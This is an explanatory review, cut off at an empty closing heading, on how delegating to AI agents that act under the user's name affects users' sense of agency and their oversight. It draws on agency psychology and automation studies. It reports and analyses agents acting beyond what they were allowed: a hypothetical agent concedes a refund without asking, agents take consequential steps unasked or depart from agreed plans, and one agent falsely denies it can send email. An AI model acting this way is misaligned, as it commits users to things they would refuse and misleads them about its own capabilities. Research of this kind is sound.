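# How delegating to autonomous agents affects users' sense of authorship and their oversight

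## What it means for an agent to act as its user

An AI agent plans and carries out actions through software tools and accounts, whereas an ordinary chatbot produces text for the person to use. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, an analysis by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues of usage data from OpenAI's coding and office-work agent Codex, treats this difference as one of degree, counting a system as more agentic the more it can do on a user's behalf, such as running commands or creating and changing files. Many agents act through the user's own accounts. They send email from the user's address, submit code under the user's name and pay with the user's card, so the actions appear to other people, and in the records, to be the user's own. Psychologists have long studied how people come to experience an action as their own, mostly using simple button presses. Researchers have only recently begun to ask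 what happens to that experience when a person delegates the action to software, and whether people supervise an agent less well when they are unsure who did what.

Suppose the owner of a small business tells an agent with access to the business's mailbox to "sort out the supplier problem". The agent reads in the correspondence that the supplier, which once took money off a bill because of a late delivery, now wants that money back. It sends an email from the owner's address agreeing to pay. The owner would have refused if the agent had asked first. Milder versions of this already happen. Vogel (2026) recounts in *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?* that the investor Katie Jacobs Stanton said in summer 2026 that her assistant had sent an innocuous email on her behalf without consulting her.

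Someone who asks who conceded the refund might mean any of five things. The first is who caused the concession. The agent chose to concede and wrote the message, but the user set it going, and the company that built the agent influenced how readily it stops to ask. The second is who feels they did it, which may not match the facts. A user who finds the message in the sent folder, with their own address and phrasing, may or may not have some sense of having written it. The third is what the user remembers. Six months later, when the message sits among dozens of their own emails, they may remember conceding the refund or refusing it. The fourth is who appears to have conceded, since the supplier sees only a concession over the user's signature. The fifth is who has to answer for it, either by paying or by persuading the supplier, and perhaps eventually a court, that the message is not binding.

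Some of these distinctions are standard in psychology. Haggard (2026), in *Sense of Agency*, distinguishes the objective facts of agency (who did what), the experience of having done it, and the judgement people reach about it. On this account, a court's verdict is an outside judgement of agency, which may draw on what the defendant reports having felt or contradict it. Everyday usage and much research usage do not separate these questions. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, note that writers on human-computer interaction often use "agency" and "control" interchangeably. An experiment that measures whether people feel in control does not measure whether they remember correctly or whether they will pay.

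### Delegation, agency and ownership

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) defines delegation as the transfer of authority to carry out a task, and points out that discretion is transferred with it. People instruct agents in ordinary language, which leaves most of the "how" open. The agent interprets the request, makes a plan, chooses actions and decides how to report them, and at each stage it can complete the task in a way the user did not intend. A user who writes "Sort out the supplier problem" gives the agent a lot of discretion. It is arguable whether that includes discretion to give away money, since the user would say no but the instruction did not exclude it. So what people delegate can differ from what they think they delegate, regardless of their sense of agency.

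The sense of agency is the experience of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. Following earlier psychologists, Didion and colleagues divide it into a feeling and a judgement. The feeling of agency is an immediate, unreflective background experience that people mostly notice when something fails to go as expected. The judgement of agency is the considered answer people give afterwards to "did I cause that?", which researchers collect with rating scales or a yes/no question. The feeling is harder to measure, because asking about it invites a judgement. The usual indirect measure is intentional binding. People who press a key and hear a tone a moment later perceive the two as closer together in time than they were, an effect that Haggard describes as absent when the movement is passive. Researchers dispute how well this effect tracks the feeling of agency. One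 reason for caution is that a meta-analysis cited by Haggard found a weaker effect when people merely watch someone else act.

People's feeling of agency can differ from their judgement of what they caused. In a study by Didion and colleagues, participants who gave instructions to a computer showed no feeling of agency over the final outcome, yet judged that they had caused it if the outcome was meaningful and their command specific. The supplier instruction is very unspecific. If the result carries over from a game-like task to a mailbox, which is quite uncertain, the user may neither feel nor judge that they conceded the refund. Haggard remarks that "did you do that?" can be a bizarre question when there is no other possible cause, and in most laboratory studies the participant's button press is the only cause of the tone. An agent in the mailbox is another possible cause, so the question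 makes sense there, and the user may answer it wrongly.

Authorship means having produced an act or a work, or being believed by others to have produced it, regardless of how one feels about it. The two parts of this definition identify different authors for the refund email, since the agent composed it but the supplier credits the user with it. Psychological ownership is the feeling that a result is "mine", whoever produced it or legally owns it. A user might well feel that the supplier relationship and the settlement are theirs while remembering that the agent wrote the email. Someone who says "my email" may therefore mean that they wrote it, or only that it concerns their own affairs, and researchers whose questionnaire does not separate these meanings will count both as confusion.

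Oversight is the user's supervision of what the agent does, and it is effective when it finds and corrects the agent's errors. A user who opens every message and catches no errors is active, and may feel careful, but is not effective. On the related question of control, *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that having the final choice over whether to use an AI's output does not by itself establish control over the action that output carries out.

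Calibrated trust is reliance that rises and falls with how reliable the agent is on the task at hand. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, uses the term more loosely when it reports that they "calibrate trust per task". The students gave the agent wide latitude for advice and low-stakes work, but wanted it to ask before doing anything irreversible that outsiders would see. They later regretted unauthorised actions more than incorrect output. Adjusting oversight to how serious an error would be is sensible, but calibration in the strict sense requires adjusting to how likely the error is. The business owner could insist on approving every outgoing email and still be badly wrong about how often the agent misreads a dispute.

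### Drafting, asking and acting alone

How much the user takes part can vary separately from whose name goes on the result. The refund email could have come about in any of six ways:

| What the agent does | With the user's name on the result | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts | The user reads the email and sends it as their own | The user passes the text on as the work of an AI assistant |
| Acts after approval | The agent shows the email, the user clicks "approve", and it leaves from the user's address | The user approves it and it leaves from an address belonging to the agent |
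| Acts alone | The user finds the email in the sent folder later, or never | The supplier receives a concession that visibly comes from software |

In the story, the agent acted alone under the user's name. If it had only drafted the message, the user would presumably have read the sentence agreeing to the refund and deleted it. But a user who had just approved thirty harmless messages might have let it through, and the record would then show a human decision even though the user had hardly made one.

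The three rows simplify what people want. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) judged separately how much of the work an AI should do, how closely people should stay involved, how much the AI should lead, and who should keep authority over consequential decisions. Someone can want the agent to do all of the writing without making any of the decisions. The business owner probably wanted this but had no obvious way to express it in a five-word instruction.

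Agents do not always keep to the arrangement their users set up. Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and found 6,623 cases in which an agent departed from what its user expected. In 11.5% of these the agent strayed from the expected course, such as a plan it had agreed with the user. In 4.2% it took a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking, and in 0.8% it left its role, as when an agent meant to give advice began rewriting the document. The researchers make clear that these figures, which are shares of complaints, do not measure how often agents misbehave. The complaints do show that users can be wrong about the arrangement. One person complained that an agent had denied being able to email anyone while it had a working connection to Gmail.

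Estimates of how common delegation is depend heavily on what is counted. *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* (Rijo, 2026) reports a survey of 7,675 people that put the share of US adults using agentic AI at 8%. *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026), published five weeks later, reports a survey by the fraud-prevention company SEON in which 68% of 2,026 US adults said they use an AI agent at least weekly for a personal task. Five weeks of growth cannot explain such a large gap, and the most likely reason is that respondents understood different things by "agent".

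Questions about concrete tasks give more reliable evidence. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports a July survey in which 20% of 1,106 employed US adults said that AI now handles at least one task that used to go to a coworker or contractor. That figure covers all delegation to AI, including to chatbots. The best public evidence on agents that act in shared spaces comes from the code-hosting site GitHub. Amplifying (2026), which keeps a daily index of coding agents, sampled the 1,990 most recent public pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) there. As of December 1, 2026, 17.8% of them carried a visible sign of an agent. The count excludes work that an agent did under a developer's name without leaving any mark, which is the work where authorship is most open to confusion.

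### From shared identity to weak oversight

The worry is that when an agent acts under the user's identity and the user does little while the task runs, the user becomes unsure, or mistaken, about which decisions were theirs. This blurred authorship would then make the user worse at monitoring results, taking responsibility and calibrating their trust in the agent. In the example, the owner scrolls past the concession because it looks like one more of their own emails. When the supplier's invoice arrives, they either pay it without asking how it came about or blame the software and do nothing more. The next month they give the agent the same freedom, because they never registered a mistake to learn from.

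This is a hypothesis, and the blurring it describes can go in two opposite directions. Overclaiming is treating something the agent decided or made as one's own doing. For example, the owner finds the concession, takes it for a decision they made in a busy week, and defends it to their accountant. Disowning is treating something one delegated or approved as the agent's doing alone, as when a person says "the AI did that" after supplying the instruction and the mailbox and setting no limit. Both ideas draw on two errors Haggard describes: the false positive, where people feel they did something they did not do, and the false negative, where they did something and do not feel responsible for the outcome. The fit is loose because Haggard's errors are mistakes of experience, which one can check against the fact of who acted. In delegation that fact has several parts, so a person can disown an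 act while saying only true things, such as "I never wrote that email."

Overclaiming and disowning are likely to cause different failures. A user who overclaims has accepted responsibility, possibly more than they should, but has no reason to look for the agent's mistake because they see its actions as their own. A user who disowns the agent's actions may see the mistake, and even trust the agent less afterwards, but still not feel that they should apologise or should have checked. So a finding that delegation lowers the sense of agency supports the worry about disowning and, if anything, counts against overclaiming. One person could also do both, claiming the deals that went well and disowning the refund.

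Each link in the chain needs its own evidence. To test the first, researchers would need to vary whose name is on the result, or how much the user takes part, and then ask people which decisions were theirs. To test the later ones, they would need to count the errors people catch and measure whether people accept blame or consequences, and whether they rely on the agent more when it is more accurate. Asking users how well they supervise is a poor substitute. When Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users to recall a time an agent had let them down, only 36 described a specific delegation failure, and the kinds of failure that participants rated most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice.

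The later links are hard to test because low involvement could damage oversight directly, rather than by blurring authorship. A user who never sees the refund email cannot correct it, even if they know that the agent sends such emails. To show that blurred authorship does harm of its own, an experiment would have to hold the user's involvement fixed and change only whose act the email appears to be. The distinction matters in practice because, if lack of involvement does all the damage, giving the agent its own name and address would let the supplier see who wrote the email but do very little to help the user catch it.

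## How people tell their own actions from those of others

People rarely wonder whether they raised their own arm, but the brain has to work this out. Haggard describes patients with damage to the middle of the frontal lobes whose hand reaches for nearby objects while they experience the movement as involuntary. Some people with psychosis feel that an outside force produces their actions, and a few feel that they control events they have no influence on. The sense of agency can therefore be missing or misplaced, and psychologists disagree about what evidence it normally rests on. The three main accounts base it on signals from the body, the person's own thoughts, or a weighted mixture of cues. The disagreement matters for AI agents because delegation removes some of this evidence and leaves the rest. If an agent emails a refund from a business owner's address, the owner made no movement that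 produced the email, but they did want the dispute settled and their name is on the message.

### Comparing the result with the body's prediction

The comparator model goes back to the question of why a room appears to stay still when the eyes move, even though its image shifts across the retina. The nineteenth-century scientist Hermann von Helmholtz argued that the brain uses its own command to the eye muscles to predict this shift and subtracts it before the person becomes aware of it.

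The model extends this idea to actions in general. When a person wants a result, the motor areas of the brain send a command to the muscles. A copy of that command, called the efference copy, goes to an internal model of the body, which estimates how the movement should look and feel. The brain then compares this estimate with the actual sensory feedback. If the two match, the person experiences the movement as their own. For example, someone who types a "k" expects a slight resistance under the finger and a "k" on the screen, and feels that they typed it when both occur. If the letter appeared a second late, or an "m" appeared instead, the mismatch would weaken that feeling.

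This gives a clear mechanism, and researchers broadly accept that prediction plays a key part, but Haggard raises two difficulties. First, when everything goes as intended, the comparison produces no signal, and it is unclear how that could create a positive experience of having done something. People who bake a soufflé taste it and are pleased with it, although on a strict reading of the model the brain should have cancelled the taste. Second, people also work out what they did after the event, using the same causal reasoning they apply to everything else. They can conclude "I must have done that" without any special signal from the motor system.

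### Inferring authorship from one's own thoughts

The psychologists Wegner and Wheatley built a theory around this reasoning after the event in *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999). They argued that people experience an action as willed when they interpret their own thought as its cause, much as they see one billiard ball as causing another to move. This interpretation can be wrong. Suppose someone in a park on a windless day thinks that a certain branch is about to move, and it does. If they looked away, looked back and thought it again, and the branch moved again, they would probably begin to feel that they were moving it.

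The example also shows three conditions that the feeling should depend on. The thought has to come before the event (priority), because if the branch moved first, the thought would just be an observation. The thought also has to match the event (consistency), because a thought about the branch would be irrelevant if a chicken fell over instead. Finally, there must be no other obvious cause (exclusivity), because if a lumberjack was shaking the tree, the person would credit the lumberjack.

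Wegner and Wheatley suggest that priority requires the thought to come shortly before the act, which makes the theory awkward to apply to delegation. They offer two rough estimates of the interval, both guesses by analogy. One is about three seconds, the time it takes the mind to flip between two views of an ambiguous figure. The other is about thirty seconds, the time people can hold an item in short-term memory without rehearsing it. On either estimate, a plan made days ahead contributes little to the experience of will unless the plan comes back to mind as the person acts.

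They tested the timing with an experiment modelled on the Ouija board and named after the *I Spy* picture books. Each of 51 students sat across a table from a confederate, who worked for the experimenters but posed as another student. Both put their fingertips on a small board mounted on a computer mouse and together moved a cursor around a picture of about fifty toys. Every thirty seconds or so they stopped, and the student rated the stop on a line from "I allowed the stop to happen" to "I intended to make the stop". The student also heard occasional words, such as "swan", through headphones, which the experimenters passed off as a mild distraction. On four trials the confederate followed secret instructions to stop the cursor on a particular toy. The student heard the name of that toy 30 seconds before the stop, 5 seconds before, 1 second before, or 1 second after.

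The students rated these forced stops 52% intended on average, only slightly less than the 56% they gave to stops that the confederate left to them. Their ratings were higher when they heard the word 1 or 5 seconds before the stop than when they heard it 30 seconds before or just afterwards. Hearing a word did not make students steer towards the toy on the stops that the confederate left to them.

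The experiment provides only limited evidence. The confederate often failed to force the stop, so each timing had usable answers from only 27 to 40 of the 51 students, and just eight students had usable answers for all four timings. The effect of timing was only just statistically significant. The rating scale was also a problem because neither end meant "my partner did this". The students really were moving the board with someone else, so they may have been reporting their share in a joint action. That would be a much smaller mistake than believing that one of their thoughts had moved the cursor.

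In *Vicarious Agency* (2004), Wegner, Sparrow and Winerman tested whether people can feel control over movements that someone else makes. Each participant stood in front of a mirror with their arms hidden under a smock, while a helper stood out of sight behind them and put their own arms through the sleeves. The helper followed recorded instructions, such as waving hello with the right hand. Participants who heard each instruction along with the helper gave their control over the arms an average rating of 3.00 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.05 for those who heard nothing. Hearing the instructions did not significantly increase their feeling that the arms belonged to them.

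In the paper's two follow-up experiments, previews again increased the sense of control, but only when they matched the movements and came before them. In one experiment, with 137 participants, the average rating was 2.46 for those who heard the right instructions, 1.77 for those who heard the wrong ones and 1.74 for those who heard none. In the other, instructions that came three seconds after the movement had no effect. The experimenters also asked some participants to tap their legs during the session, so that they could not secretly copy the gestures, and their ratings were about the same as those of other participants who heard previews. These results are stronger evidence for priority and consistency than the *I Spy* study, but the effects are modest. Every average was below the middle of the scale, so the typical participant still mostly denied controlling the arms.

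In both experiments people overclaimed, treating some of what another person did as their own action. People also make the opposite error. Wegner and Wheatley describe experiments by Wegner and Fuller in which students tried to sense the tiny muscle movements of a partner whose fingers rested on theirs, and to press "yes" or "no" on the partner's behalf. The questions were easy, and the students believed that the partner could hear them, but the partner heard nothing. The students answered 87% of the questions correctly, which can only have come from their own knowledge, yet they credited the partner with 37% of the influence. The presence of another plausible author was enough for them to attribute part of their own actions to that person.

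None of these set-ups involves an event that happens elsewhere without any help from the participant's body. *Everyday Magical Powers*, by Pronin, Wegner and colleagues, comes closest. It reports that people were more likely to believe they had harmed someone with a voodoo hex if the researchers had first led them to think ill of the victim. Spectators at a basketball-shooting session likewise felt more responsible for a player's success if they had thought positively about it beforehand. A thought that matches a result can therefore help convince people that they influenced it, even when, unlike an agent's user, they had no physical means of doing so.

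### Weighing several cues at once

According to cue integration theory, as Mariano, Stanco and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting*, the brain combines signals from the body with thoughts about the action, and weights them differently depending on what the person is doing. The feeling of agency draws mainly on signals from movement and the senses, while the judgement of agency depends more on beliefs, intentions and context. Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022), in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, likewise distinguish internal cues, such as motor signals, from external ones, such as the situation. In an old experiment by Nielson, which Wegner and colleagues recount, participants trusted their eyes over the sensations from their own arm. They believed they were watching their own gloved hand draw a line, but a mirror was showing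 them the experimenter's. When the experimenter's hand strayed to the right, they moved their own hand to the left to correct it.

Perception researchers have a standard formula for combining noisy cues. Each cue i gives a reading x_i with a typical error of s_i, and the combined estimate is

estimate = sum of w_i x_i, where w_i = (1/s_i²) / sum of (1/s_j²)

Each cue's weight is inversely proportional to the square of its error, so a cue with twice the error gets a quarter of the weight. If the errors are independent and the cues are right on average, these weights give the weighted average with the least error.

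In this invented example, 1 means "certainly my doing", 0 means "certainly not", and a smaller s means a more reliable cue. A user finds an email in their sent folder that fits what they remember wanting. Their intention gives a reading of 0.8, and they remember it clearly (s = 0.2). The name on the email is theirs, which gives a reading of 1.0, but names are less reliable (s = 0.4). Each cue is weighted by 1/s², so the intention gets 1/0.04 = 25 and the name gets 1/0.16 = 6.25, or 80% and 20% of the total. The estimate is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.84. If the email had carried another name, that reading would be 0 and the estimate would be 0.64. The name changes the estimate by 0.20, but the user would lean towards "mine" in both cases.

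If the user only vaguely remembers what they wanted, the intention cue is less reliable. If its error rises to 0.6, its share of the weight falls to 31% and the name's share rises to 69%.

| | User's name on the email | Another name on the email |
|---|---|---|
| Clear memory of the intention (s = 0.2) | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Vague memory of the intention (s = 0.6) | 0.94 | 0.25 |

Treating an account name as a cue extends the theory beyond what researchers have established. Most of the evidence that people weight cues by reliability comes from studies of perception. *Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling* (Tanaka, 2024) cites timing experiments in which people relied less on an event when the experimenters made it harder to perceive. Nobody has measured how reliable the name on an email is as a cue. When an agent works through the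 user's account, the user's name also appears on every message, whichever of them wrote it, so the name can't show who did. A user who kept this in mind would give the name no weight. Experiments could test whether real users discount it like this or go on reading it as they did when only they could send from that address.

The formula also assumes that the cues concern the same event. Tanaka points out that merging unrelated signals makes an estimate worse, so the brain must first judge whether the signals are related. Researchers model this as causal inference. The observer starts with an expectation that one event causes the other, checks it against the evidence, and combines the signals to the extent that a causal link seems likely. For the sent email, this would mean judging whether "I wanted this settled" and "this message settles it" are related before averaging them.

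### Measuring agency through the perception of time

All three accounts need measurements. *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* warns that explicit reports of agency may reflect what participants think the experimenter wants. Intentional binding is less prone to this problem because participants do not know what the researchers are looking for, so they are unlikely to fake a shortened sense of time.

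Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002), in *Voluntary action and conscious awareness*, introduced the measure using a method that the physiologist Benjamin Libet had made famous. Nine participants watched a clock hand that took 2.56 seconds to go round. In some blocks, they either pressed a key whenever they liked or heard a tone, and reported where the hand had been at that moment. This gave a baseline for each person's errors. In other blocks, the key press produced a tone 250 milliseconds later, and participants judged the time of either the press or the tone. Subtracting the baseline errors from the errors in these blocks shows how far one event shifts the perceived time of the other.

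When participants caused the tone by pressing a key, they perceived the press 15 milliseconds later than at baseline and the tone 46 milliseconds earlier, so the gap seemed 61 milliseconds shorter. The researchers then made the finger twitch by stimulating the motor cortex with a magnetic pulse. Participants perceived the twitch 27 milliseconds earlier than at baseline and the tone 31 milliseconds later, so the gap seemed 58 milliseconds longer. A pulse over a different brain area, which made a click but caused no movement, produced only small shifts. Haggard and colleagues concluded that the brain specifically binds intentional actions to their effects.

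In many newer studies, participants estimate the gap between an action and its effect directly, for instance by moving a slider, instead of using a clock. Shorter estimates count as stronger binding. This interval estimation is easier to use in complicated tasks because participants do not have to watch a clock, but it measures only the total change, not how much the perceived time of the action or the effect shifted.

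The clock method can make that separation, and it provides some of the evidence that people reconstruct their actions afterwards. Haggard describes experiments that varied how often a key press produced a tone. When it usually did, people perceived the press as late even on trials without a tone, so they must have been anticipating it. When the tone was rarer, they perceived the press as late only on trials where it sounded. The tone had changed when they thought they pressed, even though it came after the press, which a purely predictive comparator cannot explain.

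### Whether binding measures agency at all

Critics question whether binding is a good measure of the feeling of agency because they think it depends on something more general than acting intentionally, either believing that one event caused the other or just being able to predict when things will happen. There was a hint of this in the original paper's second experiment, which had twelve participants. Haggard and colleagues found that the perceived time of the tone moved 97 milliseconds towards the key press when the delay was always 250 milliseconds, but only 32 milliseconds when delays of different lengths came in random order. The participants' intention to press was the same in both cases, and only the predictability of the tone differed.

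Later studies removed the participant's own intention. Tanaka lists findings of similar compression after forced actions, after other people's actions, and between causally linked events that nobody's movement triggered. In a virtual-reality experiment published by Suzuki and colleagues in 2019, people who passively watched a replica of their own arm press a button showed as much compression as people who pressed it. Desantis, Hughes and Waszak (2012), in *Intentional Binding Is Driven by the Mere Presence of an Action*, found that binding did not depend on motor prediction of the effect and suggested that control over the effect's timing might be enough. They thought it premature to say whether this weakened the link between binding and the sense of agency.

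*A Bayesian psychophysics model of sense of agency* offers an explanation of the magnetic-pulse result that doesn't involve intention. The result looks like the best evidence for intention, since the same finger moved and the effect reversed. If people expect a certain gap between causes and effects, and their perception of each gap drifts towards that expectation, gaps that seem longer than expected will shrink and shorter ones will stretch. People perceived the involuntary twitch very late, by 83 milliseconds at baseline, so the gap after it already seemed short. One mechanism could therefore produce both compression and stretching.

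The published averages suggest that a pull towards a single expected length explains the direction of the shifts better than their size. Given the baseline errors, the gap after a voluntary press should have seemed 259 milliseconds long but seemed 198, while the gap after a twitch should have seemed 182 but seemed 240. A pull towards one length could not reverse which gap seemed longer. But the data come from nine people, and a discrepancy of about 40 milliseconds could easily be noise. Tanaka later tested models of this family on 76 people who made voluntary key presses, and the models generally fitted better than those without causal inference. The fitted values suggested that people expect their actions to have immediate effects. Binding grew with longer delays in that study but shrank with them in the 2002 study, so even the basic pattern is not entirely stable.

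Woolford and Suzuki (2026) make the most direct case for predictability in *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*. They recruited 46 students in 23 pairs and analysed the time estimates of 41. Each student used a motorised arm to move a cursor and press a virtual button, then estimated the delay before a tone. Sometimes the student had sole control, sometimes they shared the cursor with their partner, and sometimes they shared it with a computer that picked a button and pulled their hand towards it. The students also rated how far they had felt they were acting intentionally, on a scale from -3 to +3. The ratings averaged 2.57 when alone, 0.24 with the partner and -2.24 with the computer, but average time estimates did not differ reliably between the three conditions. Woolford and Suzuki attribute this to the computer's smooth, regular movement, which made the moment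 of the press easy to predict.

Yet the study also contains evidence that binding is linked to agency. When two people shared the cursor, those who felt they had pressed the button intentionally gave much shorter estimates than those who did not. The partner who tended to lead the movement also showed stronger binding. The researchers also attribute this to prediction, since whoever leads can better predict what comes next. They may be right, but control and predictability rise together in such a task, and the experiment cannot really separate their effects. The lack of an average difference is also hard to interpret. In the shared conditions, estimates clustered towards the middle of the range, which suggests that people were less certain of the timing. The researchers also left out a condition without any action because they considered such baselines misleading, so the result does not show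 whether binding was equally strong or equally absent in all three conditions.

Mariano and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that compression is systematically greater for active than for passive movements, that it appears within time windows typical of everyday actions, and that it is abnormal in patients with a disturbed sense of agency, such as people with schizophrenia who believe that others control them. Haggard adds that binding weakens when someone coerces the participant into acting. A coerced key press causes its tone just as reliably as a free one, so causality alone should not explain the difference. Critics can still accept some effect of intention. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* acknowledges that some studies find one but describes it as rather small. *The developmental profile of temporal binding* reports mixed evidence from adults: some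 studies find more binding for people's own actions than for actions they observe, while others find no difference.

Mariano and colleagues asked 70 adults in virtual reality to switch on a lightbulb, either by pressing a button or through a passive movement of the hand. Participants always reported more agency when they had pressed the button. Binding appeared only in the group whose virtual hands moved along with their real ones, and only at the shortest delay, 200 milliseconds. The researchers conclude that the still virtual hands removed the implicit feeling of agency but left the explicit judgement intact. Someone who doubts the binding measure could argue that the moving hands simply made the cause easier to see.

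The critics have the stronger argument on the main point. Perceived causality and predictable timing can produce binding without intention, though intention may strengthen it somewhat. A change in binding is therefore weak evidence that someone's feeling of agency has changed, unless the experiment held predictability constant. A more basic problem for studying agents is that these experiments used delays of well under a second, while an agent may send an email twenty minutes after the instruction. Researchers can learn something from binding about the moment when a user presses "send" or "approve", but not about how the user experiences what the agent does afterwards.

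### When the agent acts later and out of sight

In the refund story, the agent agreed to pay while the owner was busy with other work. The owner's last relevant motor command submitted the instruction, and the predicted result, text appearing in a window, followed at once. The owner's brain sent no command to any muscle to write the refund email, so the comparator had no prediction or bodily feedback to compare. The model therefore predicts that the owner would feel no agency over the email. It also predicts that an agent's mistake would not trigger the jolt people get when their own finger hits the wrong key, because that error signal requires a failed prediction.

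An approval button gives the comparator a movement and a result to compare again, though this may not be useful. The owner clicks, and the button responds as expected. Haggard notes that people routinely make a small movement to reach a distant goal, such as clicking on a travel website to book a trip abroad, and that few experiments have looked at how the experience of the movement relates to the experience of the goal. A person who clicks "approve" thirty times may have a normal feeling of agency over the clicks but hardly any over what the thirty messages agreed to.

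The theory of apparent mental causation gives a more conditional answer. Applied strictly, its time limit rules out an experience of will, because the owner's thought came long before the email. But the owner may think about the dispute again just before opening the sent folder, and then find a message that deals with it. Wegner and Wheatley also allow that people sometimes claim an act as intended after the fact, when the other conditions are strong enough to make up for the missing thought. Much then depends on whether the result matches what the owner had in mind. A polite email proposing a phone call would match, and the owner might well take it for their own. The refund matches the wish to have the matter settled but conflicts with the wish to keep the money, so the theory makes no definite prediction until someone specifies which thought the owner has in mind.

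The agent's visibility affects exclusivity. An owner who sees no trace of the agent on a message overlooks the obvious rival cause and is more likely to overclaim authorship. An owner who is thinking about the agent may treat it like the partner in Wegner and Fuller's experiments and credit it with choices that came from the owner's own instruction. The same person could make both mistakes, depending on what the screen shows.

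Cue integration implies that an owner's judgment of who made a decision can change as memory fades. On the day the refund email goes out, the owner clearly remembers not wanting to pay. With the invented numbers from before, an intention cue of 0.1 (s = 0.2) and a name cue of 1.0 (s = 0.4) combine to 0.28, so the owner would conclude that the concession was probably not theirs. If the error in the intention cue has grown to 0.6 six months later, the same two readings combine to 0.72, and the owner would conclude that they probably did agree to it. The numbers are arbitrary, but the judgment shifts in this direction whenever memory of the intention fades and the owner keeps trusting the name.

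An experiment could tell these accounts apart. Researchers would have an agent send messages for people under either the user's name or the agent's, then ask the users who decided what, either the same day or months later. If only bodily signals mattered, the name would make no difference at either time. If the name works by hiding the agent as a rival cause, reminding people of the agent just before they answer should remove most of the name's effect. If people weigh the name as a cue in its own right, its effect should grow as they forget what they asked for.

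## What happens to the sense of agency when a machine carries out the action

Researchers were measuring how people experience shared control with machines well before AI agents could send email. In a typical experiment, a computer takes over part of a simple task or carries out a command, and the participant then rates how much control they had or estimates the time between two events. The effect on the sense of agency depends largely on which part of the task the machine takes over, and agency does not always shrink steadily as the machine does more. People's feeling of agency also often changes differently from their judgement of it.

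### Automating part of a task

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, tested thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory in a flight simulator. None had particular expertise in controlling an aircraft. They watched their plane follow a set route until another aircraft appeared in its path. Avoiding it took three steps: choosing a new heading, setting it with a scroll wheel, and pressing a button to engage it. After a delay of 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds, a message reported whether the manoeuvre had worked.

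The researchers compared four levels of automation. At the lowest, the participant chose the heading, set it and pressed the button. At the second level the computer chose the heading, and at the third it also set it, so the participant only pressed the button. At the highest level the computer did everything and the participant watched. After each trial, participants estimated the delay before the message. After each block of nine trials, they rated how strongly they had caused the manoeuvre, from 0 to 3.

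With each increase in automation, participants judged the delay to be longer and rated their own causal role lower. The researchers interpreted the longer delay estimates as weaker binding. Within individuals, delay estimates and causal ratings had an average correlation of -0.84, although each person's correlation was based on only four points.

This is better evidence than most binding results because the three delays came in random order at every level, so the message was equally hard to predict throughout. At the first three levels, participants also pressed the same button to produce the same message, but differed in how much they had done beforehand. Berberian and colleagues conclude that choosing and planning an action contribute to the sense of agency, in addition to any comparison between the predicted and actual result. The third level closely resembles an approval button on an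 AI agent, since the machine chooses and prepares the action and the person only confirms it. By both measures, participants at that level had a weaker sense of agency than when they chose the heading themselves, but a stronger one than when they just watched.

The study had only thirteen participants, though, and the level of automation made no significant difference at the shortest delay. Berberian and colleagues suggest that the time window for binding varies with the task, but they proposed this after seeing the result. Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019) warn in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* that people who notice several conditions tend to rate them differently even if their sense of agency is the same in all of them. This tendency may have affected the simulator ratings, because participants almost certainly noticed that the computer was doing more in some blocks than in others.

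Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021) reported a quite different pattern in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*. In two experiments with 30 adults each, participants used a joystick to keep a thin cursor at the centre of a white bar that moved unpredictably from side to side. They were not told that a computer was reducing the distance between the cursor and the centre. At 33% automation, it removed a third of the participant's error at every moment, and at 90% it removed nine-tenths. At full automation, the cursor stayed exactly on target whatever the participant did with the joystick. After each trial of about 17 seconds, participants rated their control over the cursor from 1 to 7.

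Participants reported more control at 33% automation than with no help. Their ratings at 66%, 80%, 85% and 90% did not differ significantly from those they gave without help, and they reported less control only at 95% and above. The researchers summarise this as agency rising with automation until about 90%, but the ratings rose early and then stayed roughly level. Under full automation, the cursor tracked the target perfectly, yet participants rated their control no higher than when the computer worked against them and enlarged their errors by two-thirds.

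Ueda and colleagues explain the pattern with cue integration. People roughly predict where their hand movements should put the cursor, and they also see how well they are doing. With moderate assistance, the prediction is too rough to reveal the computer's corrections, so people take good performance as evidence that they are in control. At 95% assistance, they notice the gap between their unsteady hand movements and the nearly perfect cursor.

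The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because they automated different things. In the joystick task, the automation percentage measures how much error the computer removed, not how much of the work it did. At 90% automation, participants were still steering constantly, and the cursor disappeared if they stopped moving the joystick for more than a second. In the simulator, the computer took over whole steps, starting with the decision. The joystick participants also saw their own performance improve, whereas those in the simulator watched a machine do something they could have done themselves.

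Secrecy may also explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it. Ueda and colleagues cite an experiment by Inoue and colleagues in which people took credit for an improvement even though they knew a computer was helping them. People can also lose some of their sense of agency when they perform well. Didion and colleagues describe an experiment by Coyle and colleagues in which a little computer assistance left participants' sense of agency intact but a lot reduced it, even when it helped them reach their goals.

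Wen and colleagues suggest that the sense of agency of drivers in partly automated cars may depend on whether the car does what they intended, since its exact movements never quite match what they predict. If that is right, someone could keep a sense of agency over work that a machine does almost entirely, as long as the result is what they wanted. A programmer who corrects a coding agent every minute or so resembles the joystick users and might feel fully in control of code that owes most of its quality to the machine, which would be a mild form of overclaiming. The business owner whose agent conceded a refund is much closer to the participants at the top level of the flight simulator, except that the owner was not even watching.

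### Giving orders to other people

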